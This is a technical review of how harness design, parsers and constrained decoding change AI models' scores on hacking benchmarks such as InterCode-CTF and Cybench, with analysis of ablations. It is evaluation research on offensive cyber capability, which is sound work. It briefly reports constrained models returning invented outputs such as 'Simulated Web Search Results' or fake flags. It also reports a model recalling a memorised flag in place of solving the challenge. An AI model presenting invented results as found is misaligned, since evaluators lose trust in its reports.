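The two models that already wrote valid calls gained nothing from the constraint, although nearly half their calls were wrong. With it, 31 of Qwen3-8B's 200 outputs went from invalid to valid (15.5 percentage points), but the number of correct calls rose by only 11 (5.5 points). If the constraint didn't change any of the other calls, about 35% of the repaired calls were correct, compared with 62% of those that were already valid.

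An evaluator who treats every format error as a task the model would otherwise have solved will overestimate how many flags were lost to formatting. Models may be more likely to make format errors in calls whose content is also wrong.

Verma also tested a fourth model, which wrote its calls in its own format. The scorer could read only about a fifth of them. Verma left that model out of the comparison because its score of 10.5% reflected the parser more than the model. A security evaluation that adds a newly released model to an old harness could easily have the same problem.

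Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, examined what a constraint repairs. Each question came with a list of ten tools. In half the questions one of the tools was suitable, and in the other half none was, so the right answer was "None". Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, answered in English and Korean under three conditions:

- free generation, with up to 256 tokens
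- free generation, but stopped at the end of the first line
- a single line, with a grammar that allowed only the ten names and "None"

The middle condition separates two effects of a grammar, which both limits the tokens and determines where the answer ends. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score by 20.0 percentage points on the questions where no tool was suitable, and the grammar then raised it by 19.5. Without the middle condition, the comparison would have shown only a half-point drop.

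Compared with the one-line condition, the grammar corrected 698 answers to questions where the model should have declined. In 545 of these cases (78%), the original output contained no readable answer, so at most 153 corrections replaced a readable wrong answer with the right one.

The grammar also made the models more likely to name a tool than they were under free generation. They chose the right tool more often in all six combinations of model and language, but in four of the six they became clearly worse at declining to name one, by up to 29.5 points. A hacking agent with the same tendency might submit a guess when it should keep looking, and if the harness accepts only one submission, that guess would end the run. These models are far smaller than the ones evaluators test for dangerous abilities, so the size of the effect may differ in those larger models.

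### When a schema disables the tools

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a much more serious failure, which they first noticed in a commercial agent. When the agent had both lookup tools and a schema for its final answer enabled, it stopped using the tools and filled in the answer anyway.

They reproduced this with six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini. Every task required outside information, such as whether a company was legitimate. With tools and no output schema, every model called a tool in every run. With a schema and no tools, nearly all the outputs were valid. With both, the six open-weight models never called a tool, while GPT-5.4-mini still called one in every run. Each condition had only five rounds, but that is enough to show a drop from 100% to 0% in all six models.

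Li and colleagues traced the cause through the code of SGLang, one of the two programs they used to run the models. The Qwen models start a tool call with a tag that opens with the character `<`. The output schema describes a JSON object, so the grammar requires the output to begin with a brace and gives `<` a probability of zero. The model can't begin a tool call, however likely it thought one was. (JSON does allow `<` inside a quoted string, but there it would only be text.)

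Li and colleagues told the models in the prompt that they had to use a tool, set the option that makes a tool call compulsory, cut the schema to three fields or fewer, and trained one model on up to 6,000 further examples. None of these changes produced a tool call, because the software applies the grammar after the model has calculated its probabilities. The researchers also suggest that models may give the schema priority over the tools, but the experiment can't test this while the grammar makes tool calls impossible.

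The models' output was often misleading. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists, one Qwen model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and some outputs contained a field saying that a search was needed. In a security evaluation, an agent that behaved this way would never run a command. It might return a neat report with an invented flag, and its score of zero would look like a lack of ability. The evaluator can detect the problem by checking whether the transcript contains any tool calls.

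The fix is to run the agent with tools and no schema, then make one more call with the schema and no tools to format the result. In the commercial system, this raised the share of successful runs from 0% to 100%. Anthropic's service appears to avoid the problem differently. According to its documentation, the grammar for the reply doesn't apply to tool calls, and developers can use structured output and tools in the same request. The risk is therefore greatest for evaluators who run open-weight models themselves.

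### Whether constraints harm reasoning

Having to write in a fixed format may also make a model reason less well. The dispute over this began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which compared a strict JSON mode, written format instructions, and a two-step method in which the model answers in ordinary language and then converts the answer to the required format. The two-step method did about as well as unrestricted writing. The paper concluded that strict formats may hinder tasks that need a lot of reasoning but can help with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, improved considerably in JSON mode on one set of classification questions, perhaps because it had fewer answers to choose from.

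According to Nguyen and colleagues, the company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained tests differed in other ways. Lee and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, along with writing tasks, in four formats including JSON. Across the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered scores on the reasoning problems by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6.

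The scoring gave credit for correct answers even if they broke the format, because it was meant to measure reasoning. A strict harness would reject those answers. Enforcing the format lowered the share of correct answers from 57.3% to 55.7% but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. If correctness and validity were independent, a strict harness would score 32% without enforcement and 51% with it. The gain in validity can therefore easily outweigh a slight loss in reasoning. Consistent with this, an agent on InterCode-CTF solved eight fewer tasks without structured output.

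Verma reached the opposite conclusion about what lowers accuracy. On grade-school maths problems, asking for JSON changed accuracy by only a few points, and raised it for two of the three models. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, but by 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 80.5% to 55.2%. Most of the disagreement comes from this model, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. The two studies also used different problems, so the safest reading is that the effect of enforcement depends heavily on the model and has to be measured.

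Such measurements can easily go wrong, as Verma's first attempt did. Qwen3-8B, which normally solves about 92% of these problems, scored 27% when it could write freely. Verma had left on its thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and most responses hit the token limit before they reached an answer. The token limit had caused what looked like a 27-point effect of format.

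In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proved that constrained decoding can't make a correct answer less likely if the grammar allows that answer and the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning are held fixed. The software divides the probability of each token in the answer by Z, the total probability of the tokens the grammar allows at that point. Z is never more than one, so the division can't lower the probability. If a two-token answer has a probability of 0.54, and Z is 0.9 for the first token and 0.8 for the second, its new probability is 0.54 / (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.75.

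The proof is correct, but it compares only single outputs, while an agent acts over several turns. In the earlier example, the constraint raised the probability of `submit` from 0.10 to 0.25, as the proof requires, but the agent still usually ran another command. Without the constraint, the agent might have received an error message and corrected itself on the next turn. The proof also doesn't cover constraints that apply while the model is still reasoning, because those can change the reasoning itself.

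Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models and found that constraints matched or beat free writing when the prompt and the expected format were the same. On a task that asked for the last letters of four names, six Qwen models gained between 2.8 and 5.8 points when the grammar required exactly four letters. Such a grammar enforces the format and also rules out wrong answers of the wrong length. A pattern for flags would likewise rule out wrong answers that don't match it.

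Galeone and colleagues report the least favourable results for constrained decoding. When three small models had to write JSON, only 15% to 52% of answers were both correct and valid. But neither constrained set-up told the model what format to use. Lee and colleagues left out constrained decoding without format instructions because it produces incoherent output, so the missing instructions may explain much of the poor performance. Galeone and colleagues also found that responses took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long, whereas Verma measured a throughput loss of only 5% to 21% with a recent version of vLLM. The overhead seems to depend on the software, and it matters mainly when an evaluation has a time limit.

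The newest closed models in Lee and colleagues' study scored the same or slightly lower when asked for a format. The exception was GPT-5.4 nano, which handled JSON well but scored 59 points lower in maths when a grammar forced it to write XML. It often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. Lee and colleagues think its training had covered structured output only in JSON. An evaluator who strictly enforces an unusual format could lower a strong model's score in the same way without causing any format errors.

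### Letting the model reason first

A common precaution is to put a free-text reasoning field before the action field in the schema. The Cybench agent's five headings similarly put the action last. The order matters because each token depends only on the text before it, so any reasoning the model writes after naming a tool can't affect its choice of tool.

Anthropic's service writes required fields before optional ones, so the output doesn't always follow the order in the schema. If an evaluator lists an optional `reason` field first and a required `tool` field second, the model writes the tool name before the reason. Making every field required keeps the output in the schema's order.

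A reasoning field helps most when the task takes several steps and the model would otherwise answer at once. Lee and colleagues found that OLMo 3.1 32B, when it could write freely, guessed the answers to 16% of logic puzzles without reasoning. A format that required a reasoning field prevented this and raised the model's score.

But reasoning inside a field generally works less well than reasoning before any format applies. The open-weight models lost accuracy on Lee and colleagues' maths schemas even though the schemas included a reasoning field. When the models answered freely and reformatted the answer in a second call, results improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Nguyen and colleagues found that free reasoning followed by formatting beat a JSON reasoning field for four of six models on the four-name task, though a larger model did the formatting, which may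 have helped.

The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids this by using a single response. The model reasons without restriction until it produces a particular token, and the grammar then constrains only the final answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

Models with a built-in thinking phase mostly don't need a reasoning field. Anthropic's grammar constrains only the model's reply, not its thinking. In Lee and colleagues' study, thinking improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Anthropic warns that asking its models for step-by-step reasoning in a field may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

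## Removing one component at a time on InterCode-CTF

The most direct way to measure how much structured output helps a hacking agent is to turn it off and run the same challenges again. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and measures the effect. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports seven ablations on InterCode-CTF, run for Palisade Research, a group that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones it used, so the scores are out of date, but the ablations are still useful for comparing how much a parser lowers the score with how much a weaker model does.

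### The original harness

InterCode-CTF has 100 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. A third of the challenges test general skills such as searching files, and most of the others involve reverse engineering, cryptography or forensics. In *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023), Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten turns per challenge, and it solved 40.

The prompt required the model to reply only with Bash or Python code, and to write `submit` followed by the flag once it had found it. The harness looked for code in each reply and ran it. In one of the published transcripts, GPT-4 wrote ordinary prose on its fifth turn and got an empty result, which used up one of its ten turns.

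Three other models, GPT-3.5, Vicuna-13B and StarChat-16B, couldn't consistently write code that the harness could parse, so Yang and colleagues left them out of the results. The results therefore don't show how many of the challenges those models could have solved in a format that suited them.

Turtayev and colleagues started with much the same harness. The agent had ten turns and saw only its last five actions and their results, with each result cut to at most 500 characters. The short memory or the cut-off results could hide a flag from the model even without a format error.

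With one attempt at each of 85 challenges in this harness, o1-preview solved 49, GPT-4 solved 40 and GPT-4o solved 26, although GPT-4o was more than a year newer than the version of GPT-4 tested. With ten attempts at each, GPT-4 solved 53 and GPT-4o solved 43. Turtayev and colleagues don't explain why the newer model did worse. Perhaps it wrote more prose around its commands, but that is a guess. GPT-4o later solved 71 of the same challenges with a different harness and one attempt at each, so a lack of hacking ability can't be the main reason.

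### From 26 challenges to 81

The logs showed that agents often found flags but couldn't submit them within ten turns. Turtayev and colleagues raised the limit to 12 and made several other changes at about the same time:

- The agent saw its full history, with each result cut to 3,500 characters.
- It used structured output to write its actions.
- It worked on Kali Linux, a system for security testing, with extra programs and Python packages that the model had tried to use.
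- It could no longer open interactive programs such as the text editor vim.

The next experiments compared different ways of making the model reason. In Plan&Solve, the agent listed the files, wrote a plan and followed it, then planned again before turn six. It solved 56 challenges in one attempt. In ReAct, the agent wrote a short thought before every action, and it solved 71. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method, tried five candidate actions at a time and continued from the most promising ones, but solved only 62.

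The best agent, ReAct&Plan, had 30 turns. GPT-4o did everything except a single planning step before turn 12, which o1-preview carried out. The agent solved 76 challenges in one attempt and 81 in the best of five.

The turn limit explains less of the improvement in scores than the remark about unsubmitted flags suggests. Turtayev and colleagues gave their first ReAct agent ten turns, the same as the original harness, so extra turns did not cause GPT-4o's rise from 26 solved challenges to 71. The rise came from the longer history, structured output, better tools and written thoughts, all of which changed between the two scores.

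The 2023 results also give little sign that GPT-4 ran short of turns. It took at most four turns on each challenge it solved and used all ten on each one it failed. Some of those failures may have ended one turn short of a submission, but the published transcripts of failed runs show the agent repeating itself. In one, GPT-4 found a password, submitted it as the flag, and did the same again five turns later. Turtayev and colleagues ran newer models, which may have found more of their flags late, but they give no figure for "often".

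### Scores on unequal sets of challenges

Turtayev and colleagues present their result as the latest in a series:

| Evaluation | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode authors, 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| EnIGMA, a harness with interactive tools, 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade Research, 2024, best of five | 81 of 85 | 95% |

Both the models and the challenges differ between rows. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the original 100 challenges. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, and two needed a model that could see images. The last relied on a website that had changed, so its metadata no longer matched the stored flag. They also corrected the flag format in one challenge they kept.

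It is less clear which challenges DeepMind used. In the notes to its version of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, AISI points out that DeepMind reports 19 exclusions in its main text but lists 26 in its appendix. Only 19 exclusions would leave a total of 81 challenges.

The gap between the last two rows may be smaller than it looks, because the two agents were tested on different sets of challenges. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100, while Palisade dropped 15 and tested its agent on the other 85. If EnIGMA solved none of the dropped 15, it solved 72 of the 85, or 85%. If it solved all 15, it solved 57 of the 85, or 67%. The first figure is probably closer to the truth, since most of the dropped challenges no longer worked. Palisade's agent solved 76 of the 85 in a single attempt, so its lead over EnIGMA could be as small as four challenges.

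### The seven ablations

Turtayev and colleagues started from the agent that solved 81 challenges, changed one setting at a time and again took the best of five attempts.

| Change | Solved, of 85 | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |
| Original command parsing, no structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
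| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| No extra packages | 78 | 3 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

The agent solved eight fewer challenges with the original parser, and ten fewer with a much smaller and cheaper model. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o with the original parser and GPT-4o-mini with structured output would have got scores of 73 and 71, and might have concluded that the two models were about equally good at hacking.

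This comparison probably understates the difference between the models, because GPT-4o-mini still had o1-preview to write its plan, and the challenges were easy enough for the full agent to solve nearly all of them. A harder set would have given the stronger model more room to score higher. It is safer to conclude only that changing the parser mattered about as much as changing the model on this benchmark.

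The ablations also don't test every change. Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but they never removed the written thoughts from the final agent or restored the five-action memory. Their evidence for ReAct is that it solved 71 challenges, compared with 56 for Plan&Solve.

Removing one part at a time can understate a part's importance when another part makes up for it. For example, an agent without the extra packages may be able to install them itself if it has 30 turns, but not if it has ten. GPT-4o solved 43 challenges in the original harness even with ten attempts, 38 fewer than the final agent. The losses in the table add up to only 21, excluding the changes of planner and of the model for thoughts and actions. Changes that nobody ablated, and combinations of changes, presumably account for most of the remaining 17.

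### What the eight lost challenges measure

The ablation of structured output both removed the constraint on what the model could write and brought back the old code for extracting commands from text. Either change could have caused the loss. A further run could have separated their effects by prompting for the same JSON without enforcing it, and reading the reply with a parser that tolerates small mistakes. If that agent had solved 80 challenges, the old parser would have caused the loss, and constrained decoding would have contributed almost nothing.

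Taking the best of five attempts also hides many format errors. Suppose an agent would submit the right flag on every attempt at a challenge, but a format error independently ruins half of the attempts. All five fail only 3% of the time (0.5^5), so the challenge almost always counts as solved. The same error rate has a much larger effect on a challenge that the agent would otherwise solve in 30% of attempts, lowering the chance per attempt to 15% and the chance of at least one success in five from 83% to 56%.

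So the eight lost challenges could mean that format errors were common everywhere but lowered the score only on challenges the agent rarely solved. They could equally mean that the same error recurred in all five attempts on a few challenges and was rare elsewhere. Single-attempt scores would help distinguish these explanations, but Turtayev and colleagues report one only for the full agent (76), not for the ablated versions.

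Above all, these results don't count flags that the agent found but failed to submit. The paper reports that structured output helped the agent submit flags in the correct format, write valid Bash commands and run Python reliably. Only the first of these concerns a flag the agent has already found. The eight challenges would also include any where the old parser garbled a command on turn three and the agent never found the flag.

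### What the turn limit measures

The turn-limit ablation has the same gap. An agent that solves a challenge with 30 turns but not with 10 may have found the flag on turn 10, with no turn left to submit it, or may have needed 20 turns to find it. Turtayev and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 12 because of unsubmitted flags, but they didn't test 12 turns in the ablation. That test would have come closest to counting the unsubmitted flags, because two more turns are enough to submit a flag but rarely enough to find a new one.

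Cutting the agent to ten turns may also have removed its planning step. The full agent planned just before turn 12, so a ten-turn agent would have stopped before planning unless Turtayev and colleagues moved the step. Removing the planning step lowered the score by three challenges even with all 30 turns. Another pair of scores suggests a smaller effect for turns alone. ReAct without a planning step solved 76 challenges in the main results, apparently with ten turns, and 78 in the ablation with 30. If nothing else differed, the 20 extra turns added two challenges.

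*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), a later study of the same benchmark, did find that a higher turn limit raised scores. The gains shrank as the limit rose from 10 turns to 30, partly because agents got stuck repeating one command.

### How much could be chance

Agents' results vary from run to run, so some challenges would change from solved to unsolved even if the ablation had no effect. A sign test calculates how likely such a lopsided set of changes would be by chance. It uses only the challenges whose result changed and assumes that, if the ablation had no effect, each was equally likely to be a gain or a loss. If eight challenges changed and all were losses, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5^8, or about 0.008. If only four changed and all were losses, it is 2 × 0.5^4, or 0.125.

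Those are the most favourable figures, because Turtayev and colleagues published only totals for the ablations. A net loss of eight could also be nine losses and one gain, or ten and two. The full agent left only four challenges unsolved, so there can't have been more than four gains. That puts a limit on how weak the evidence could be:

| Change | Net loss | p-value with no gains | p-value with four gains |
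|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| Original parsing | 8 | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| 10 turns | 4 | 0.125 | 0.39 |

The loss from the smaller model is hard to explain by chance, and so is the loss from the old parser, though less so. A difference of four challenges is too small to establish that the turn limit had any effect. Testing seven ablations also raises the risk that one looks significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by seven, giving 0.007, and the parser result narrowly misses that stricter threshold even in the best case.

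Each ablation probably also looks a little more damaging than it was. Turtayev and colleagues worked on the agent for weeks, testing it on the same 85 challenges, and then started the ablations from the version with the highest score. That score was probably partly luck, and a second run of the same agent might have solved 79 or 80. Palisade's later paper, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), lists luck among the reasons follow-up work gets higher scores than the original evaluation. Running the unchanged agent a few more times would have shown how much of each loss was ordinary variation.

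Structured output, together with its parser, probably did help this agent. The true effect could easily be four challenges or twelve.

### Why a schema might improve shell commands

The claim that structured output led to more valid Bash commands seems odd at first, since a schema doesn't check shell syntax. Turtayev and colleagues don't explain the improvement, so the explanation below is an inference.

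The most likely reason is that a separate field keeps other text out of the command. When a model writes "Let me look at the file first" above a command, a crude parser may send both lines to the shell, which will try to run a program called `Let`. A schema reserves one field for the command and may provide another for the remark, so the command reaches the shell intact, even if it is no better than before.

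JSON output may also help with quotation marks and line breaks. To run a short Python program from the shell, the original agent often had to put it inside quotation marks, even though the program contained quotation marks of its own. In one 2023 transcript, GPT-4 tried to write a multi-line script to a file this way and got a syntax error when it ran the file. JSON has strict rules for escaping quotation marks and line breaks inside a string, so a whole program can pass through a field unchanged. If the harness then gives the program directly to Python, the shell doesn't interpret it. This could help explain the report that Python code ran more reliably.

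The model may also have written better commands because it knew the format from training. Running the saved replies through a better parser could distinguish these explanations. If the old parser was damaging good commands, the better one would recover most of them, but it wouldn't help if the model was writing worse commands.

Reducing invalid actions, which the environment can't run, doesn't guarantee a higher score. In the original InterCode tests, Yang and colleagues compared ReAct with a simpler loop in which GPT-3.5 kept trying until it succeeded or ran out of turns. On database tasks, ReAct cut the share of invalid actions from 46.4% to 6.9%, and success rose from 47.3% to 58.7%. On Bash tasks, it cut the share from 24.9% to 20.4%, but success fell from 46.5% to 20.5%. One probable reason is that the simpler loop stopped as soon as the task was complete, while the ReAct agent had to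 decide when it had finished.

### Asking for the flags without the work

The picoCTF challenges are public, so a model may have seen their flags in training. Turtayev and colleagues suspected this because their scores were much higher than earlier ones, and because an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes produced flags from other challenges when it got stuck. In one case, an agent working on task 16 used task 54's web address, which it hadn't been given, and returned task 54's flag.

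Turtayev and colleagues tested for this by telling the agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, with up to 12 turns for each. The agent got nine right. Seven of them took only one or two turns, which the researchers interpret as a sign that those challenges were simple. Two of the seven are the same challenge, which appears twice in the benchmark.

Memorized flags can't account for much of the 95%. If all nine are among the 81 challenges the best agent solved, leaving them out changes its score from 81 of 85 to 72 of 76, which is still 95%. But the test would not detect a model that had memorized how to solve a challenge but not its flag. Turtayev and colleagues think that the training data included part of the benchmark and that the gains from their harness are real.

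Contamination is a smaller problem for the ablation than for the headline score. The agent used the same GPT-4o with and without structured output, and even a memorized flag has to reach the checker in the right form, so memorization alone doesn't explain why the agent solved eight fewer challenges with the old parser.

Newer models still recall some of these flags. Milner and colleagues describe a 2026 run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed for an InterCode-CTF challenge. The model wrote that the challenge was well known and gave the correct flag.

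### InterCode-CTF now

Strong models now score close to the maximum on this benchmark. AISI's version has 78 challenges, uses native tool calls and allows up to three submissions per attempt. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 73 challenges (93.6%) in a single attempt and GPT-5.1 solved 70 (89.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AISI left out Gemini 3 Pro because many of its attempts were still running after 40 minutes.

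Since April 2026, AISI's automatic reply to a model that stops without calling a tool has ended with a reminder to call the submit tool. AISI warns that this added sentence may lead models to submit earlier. The same update fixed a fault that made an agent loop until it reached the message limit if its output kept triggering a content filter.

Even now, a high score on InterCode-CTF is not guaranteed. In tests by Milner and colleagues, which used a different harness, six leading models got a flag in a median of 79% of runs. In about 64% of those, the transcript showed the agent carrying out an attack before the flag appeared.

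Researchers still use the benchmark to test models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, Nordio and Lotto (2026) tested two versions of Google's Gemma 4 that fit in less than 6 GB of memory. The larger one solved 25% of the challenges with one attempt at each and 41% when given five. GPT-4 solved about 41% in 2023 with one attempt.

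They also built a harness in which, after a failed attempt, the model plans new attempts from short summaries of the earlier ones. With it, the larger model solved 39% of the challenges and used about 8,700 tokens per challenge, compared with 38% and 10,900 tokens for the best of four ordinary attempts. The smaller model did not benefit. It solved 19% with about 8,000 tokens per challenge, while two ordinary attempts solved 20% with 4,800.

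## Comparing harnesses on the same tasks

An ablation shows how much a harness depends on one of its parts, while running a model in several complete harnesses shows how much its score depends on the choice of harness. Three well-known security comparisons of complete harnesses date from 2024, and their models are long out of date. A much larger comparison from November 2026 used recent models, but none of its tasks involve security.

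### Security harnesses in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four versions of the Cybench agent. Two were the five-heading format, which they call structured bash, and the terminal session. The third, action-only, dropped the reflection, plan, thought and log, so each response held just a command or an answer. The fourth gave the agent web search. All four had the same limits, including 15 turns per task, and the scores are the best of three attempts.

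| Version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tasks solved | GPT-4o, tasks solved | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, subtask score | GPT-4o, subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 7 | 7 | 51.1% | 40.1% |
| Action-only | 6 | 5 | 49.5% | 44.4% |
| Terminal session | 8 | 4 | 49.1% | 27.1% |
| Web search | 8 | 6 | 49.9% | 42.1% |

The subtask scores come from Cybench's guided mode, which allows five turns and one answer for each question about the attack. GPT-4o's subtask score was 13 points lower in the terminal than in structured bash, so chance alone probably doesn't explain its drop from seven solved tasks to four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's subtask score varied by at most two points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a terminal or a search tool lets an agent do more but makes its job more complicated, and that the net effect depends on the model.

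The main change in the action-only version was that the model no longer wrote out its reasoning. The harness still had to find a command or an answer in the text, so this was not really a test of output format. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o solved two fewer tasks but did better on the subtasks, so the effect is unclear.

Differences in the number of solved tasks mostly reflect whether the agent found the flag, because Cybench's checker accepts a flag that appears in a command's output even if the agent doesn't submit it. Subtask answers count only if the agent submits them, so some of GPT-4o's 13-point drop could come from answers it found but didn't submit within five turns.

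Partial credit can also change which model ranks first. With one attempt per task in structured bash, o1-preview had the highest subtask score of the eight models tested, at 46.8%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 43.9% on subtasks, solved seven whole tasks to o1-preview's four.

*EnIGMA*, by Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues, adds interactive tools to SWE-agent. An ordinary shell tool waits for a command to finish before returning the output, so it doesn't work for a debugger, which keeps running and waits for the next instruction. EnIGMA's commands open a debugger or a connection to a remote server and leave it running beside the main shell. The agent can send the server a password, see that it fails, search the program for a better one and return to the same connection. The harness also summarises long outputs and shows the model worked examples for each type of challenge.

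Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one attempt per challenge, this harness solved 27 of the 200 university-level challenges in the NYU CTF benchmark. The best earlier harness had solved eight, with five attempts per challenge. When Abramovich and colleagues removed the interactive tools, the summariser or the worked examples, the score fell from 27 to 22 each time.

Those losses are weak evidence about any single part. If five challenges changed from solved to unsolved and none changed the other way, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.06. The agent did better in some categories without the worked examples, so that net loss of five includes some gains, which makes chance a likelier explanation. Removing the interactive tools also had no effect on reverse engineering, where a debugger should be most useful. The rise from eight to 27 is much harder to attribute to chance, though its causes are uncertain.

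Format errors probably had little to do with it. The harness records unparseable output as a separate reason for ending a run, but the vast majority of failed runs ended because they reached the $3 cost cap. Two smaller features could help the agent submit a flag it has found. If a command times out, the agent still sees whatever the command had printed, so it can read a flag from a script that prints it and then hangs. The agent can also submit several flags in one run, and it learns whether each is correct.

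In 2024, Google's Project Naptime raised the top score on a set of buffer overflow tasks from 5% to 100%. In these tasks, the model has to find an input that overruns a program's memory. The original test asked for an answer without letting the model run anything. Naptime gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter, along with more room to reason. Because Naptime made these changes together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. But a model that can run the program can check a guess and correct it, which a better answer format alone wouldn't allow.

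### Format or better tools

GPT-4o's results on InterCode-CTF give a rough idea of how much output format contributes. The model solved 26 of 85 challenges with Palisade's first harness and 71 with Palisade's ReAct harness, which used structured output. With EnIGMA, which extracts actions from the model's text, GPT-4o solved 69 of the full 100, probably nearly all of them among the same 85.

A harness that parsed ordinary text therefore came close to one with structured output. This is compatible with Palisade's ablation, in which the agent lost eight challenges when it went back to the old parser. That parser was crude, whereas EnIGMA inherited SWE-agent's stricter reply format and its handling of malformed replies, so structured output may help most when the alternative is a bad parser.

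A long memory doesn't seem essential either, since EnIGMA keeps the output of only the last five commands in the conversation. Both successful harnesses had the model write a thought before each action, and both ran on machines with security programs already installed. These shared features are more likely to explain most of the gain, although no experiment has isolated their effects.

### Four harness levels on nine benchmarks

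In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) built a harness in four levels, each adding one mechanism to the level below, and ran the same tasks at every level. The 1,872 test tasks come from nine benchmarks and include questions about a supplied passage, general-knowledge questions, mathematics, spreadsheets, code and workplace procedures. They are not security tasks, but the model's result still has to pass through a harness and be accepted by a checker.

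The four models were the small, open-weight Qwen3.5-9B and three larger commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. Jin and colleagues also varied the budget and the "skill", a piece of written advice added to the prompt. Each run used either no skill or one of three. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of nearly 0.9 million runs.

The table describes the levels in general and on two of the benchmarks. In SQuAD, the answer to each question is a short phrase in a supplied passage. In Amazon SOP, the agent uses tools to carry out a long aircraft-inspection procedure.

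| Level | What it adds | SQuAD | Amazon SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0, minimal | Nothing beyond the benchmark's own prompt | No required answer format | The first invalid action ends the run |
| H1, interface | A standard interface and guidance on legal actions | The answer must go between answer tags | The first invalid action still ends the run |
| H2, execution | Error messages, with up to three retries | The harness asks again if the tags are missing or empty | The harness reports rejected or failed actions and lets the agent continue |
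| H3, reflection | One revision by the model | The model reviews its answer once | The model reviews its run, then starts again |

The harness never tells the agent whether its answer is correct. Even so, moving up one level could change a score enormously. These are the results without any skill:

| Model | SQuAD, H0 | SQuAD, H1 | Amazon SOP, H1 | Amazon SOP, H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.7 | 36.6 | 33.9 | 88.6 |
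| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 85.4 | 82.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 | 90.0 | 4.2 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 23.9 | 63.4 | 57.1 | 100.0 |

The harness still affects how recent models score. Sonnet 4.6 scored zero on SQuAD at H0, although it can obviously find a phrase in a passage. GPT-5.6-sol was the best model on SQuAD at H0 but was well behind both Claude models at H1. On Amazon SOP at H1, Sonnet 5 appeared almost unable to complete a procedure on which the much smaller Qwen model did far better.

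An evaluator can't fix this by adding a standard number of points for a better harness. Jin and colleagues tried to predict each combination's score from the scores of the others. A formula that added separate effects for the model, the skill and the harness explained 73% of the variation on average. Allowing those effects to depend on one another raised this to 81% and improved the predictions on seven of the eight benchmarks they could compare.

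### What remains after rescoring by content

Averaged over all models and skills, the SQuAD score rose from 36.65 at H0 to 80.99 at H3, a gain of 44.34 points. Jin and colleagues then rescored the saved runs, giving credit for any short response that contained a correct answer. This raised the H0 score to 93.17 and reduced the gain to 2.12 points. On Hotpot Context, a similar benchmark that supplies several passages per question, rescoring reduced the gain from 48.18 points to zero.

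A response can contain the right phrase and still be wrong, such as when it lists several candidates. Jin and colleagues read a random sample of SQuAD responses that had gained credit and estimated that 91.7% to 96.8% deserved it. The rule is slightly too generous, but not enough to change the conclusion that nearly all of the gain came from the form of the answer.

Two separate faults were responsible. At H0 the models tended to answer in sentences, but the checker accepted only the exact phrase. One question asks which company won a contest to have its advertisement shown free during Super Bowl 50. Qwen3.5-9B replied with a full sentence and scored zero, although "Death Wish Coffee" alone would have passed. A more tolerant parser didn't help, because any sentence it found would still fail an exact match.

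At H1 the problem was missing tags, and a tolerant parser did help. The average gain from H1 to H2 was 4.14 points under the original scoring, but slightly below zero once the parser could read answers without tags. An agent can likewise lose a flag because the parser can't read it or because an exact-match checker rejects it, so fixing only the parser would still leave some flags uncounted.

Requests to supply the tags account for nearly all of Qwen3.5-9B's 42-point rise from 36.6 to 78.6. At H2, 52.9% of its runs without a skill triggered such a request. The model then supplied the tags every time, and 78.2% of those answers were correct, which contributes 41.4 points (52.9% × 78.2%).

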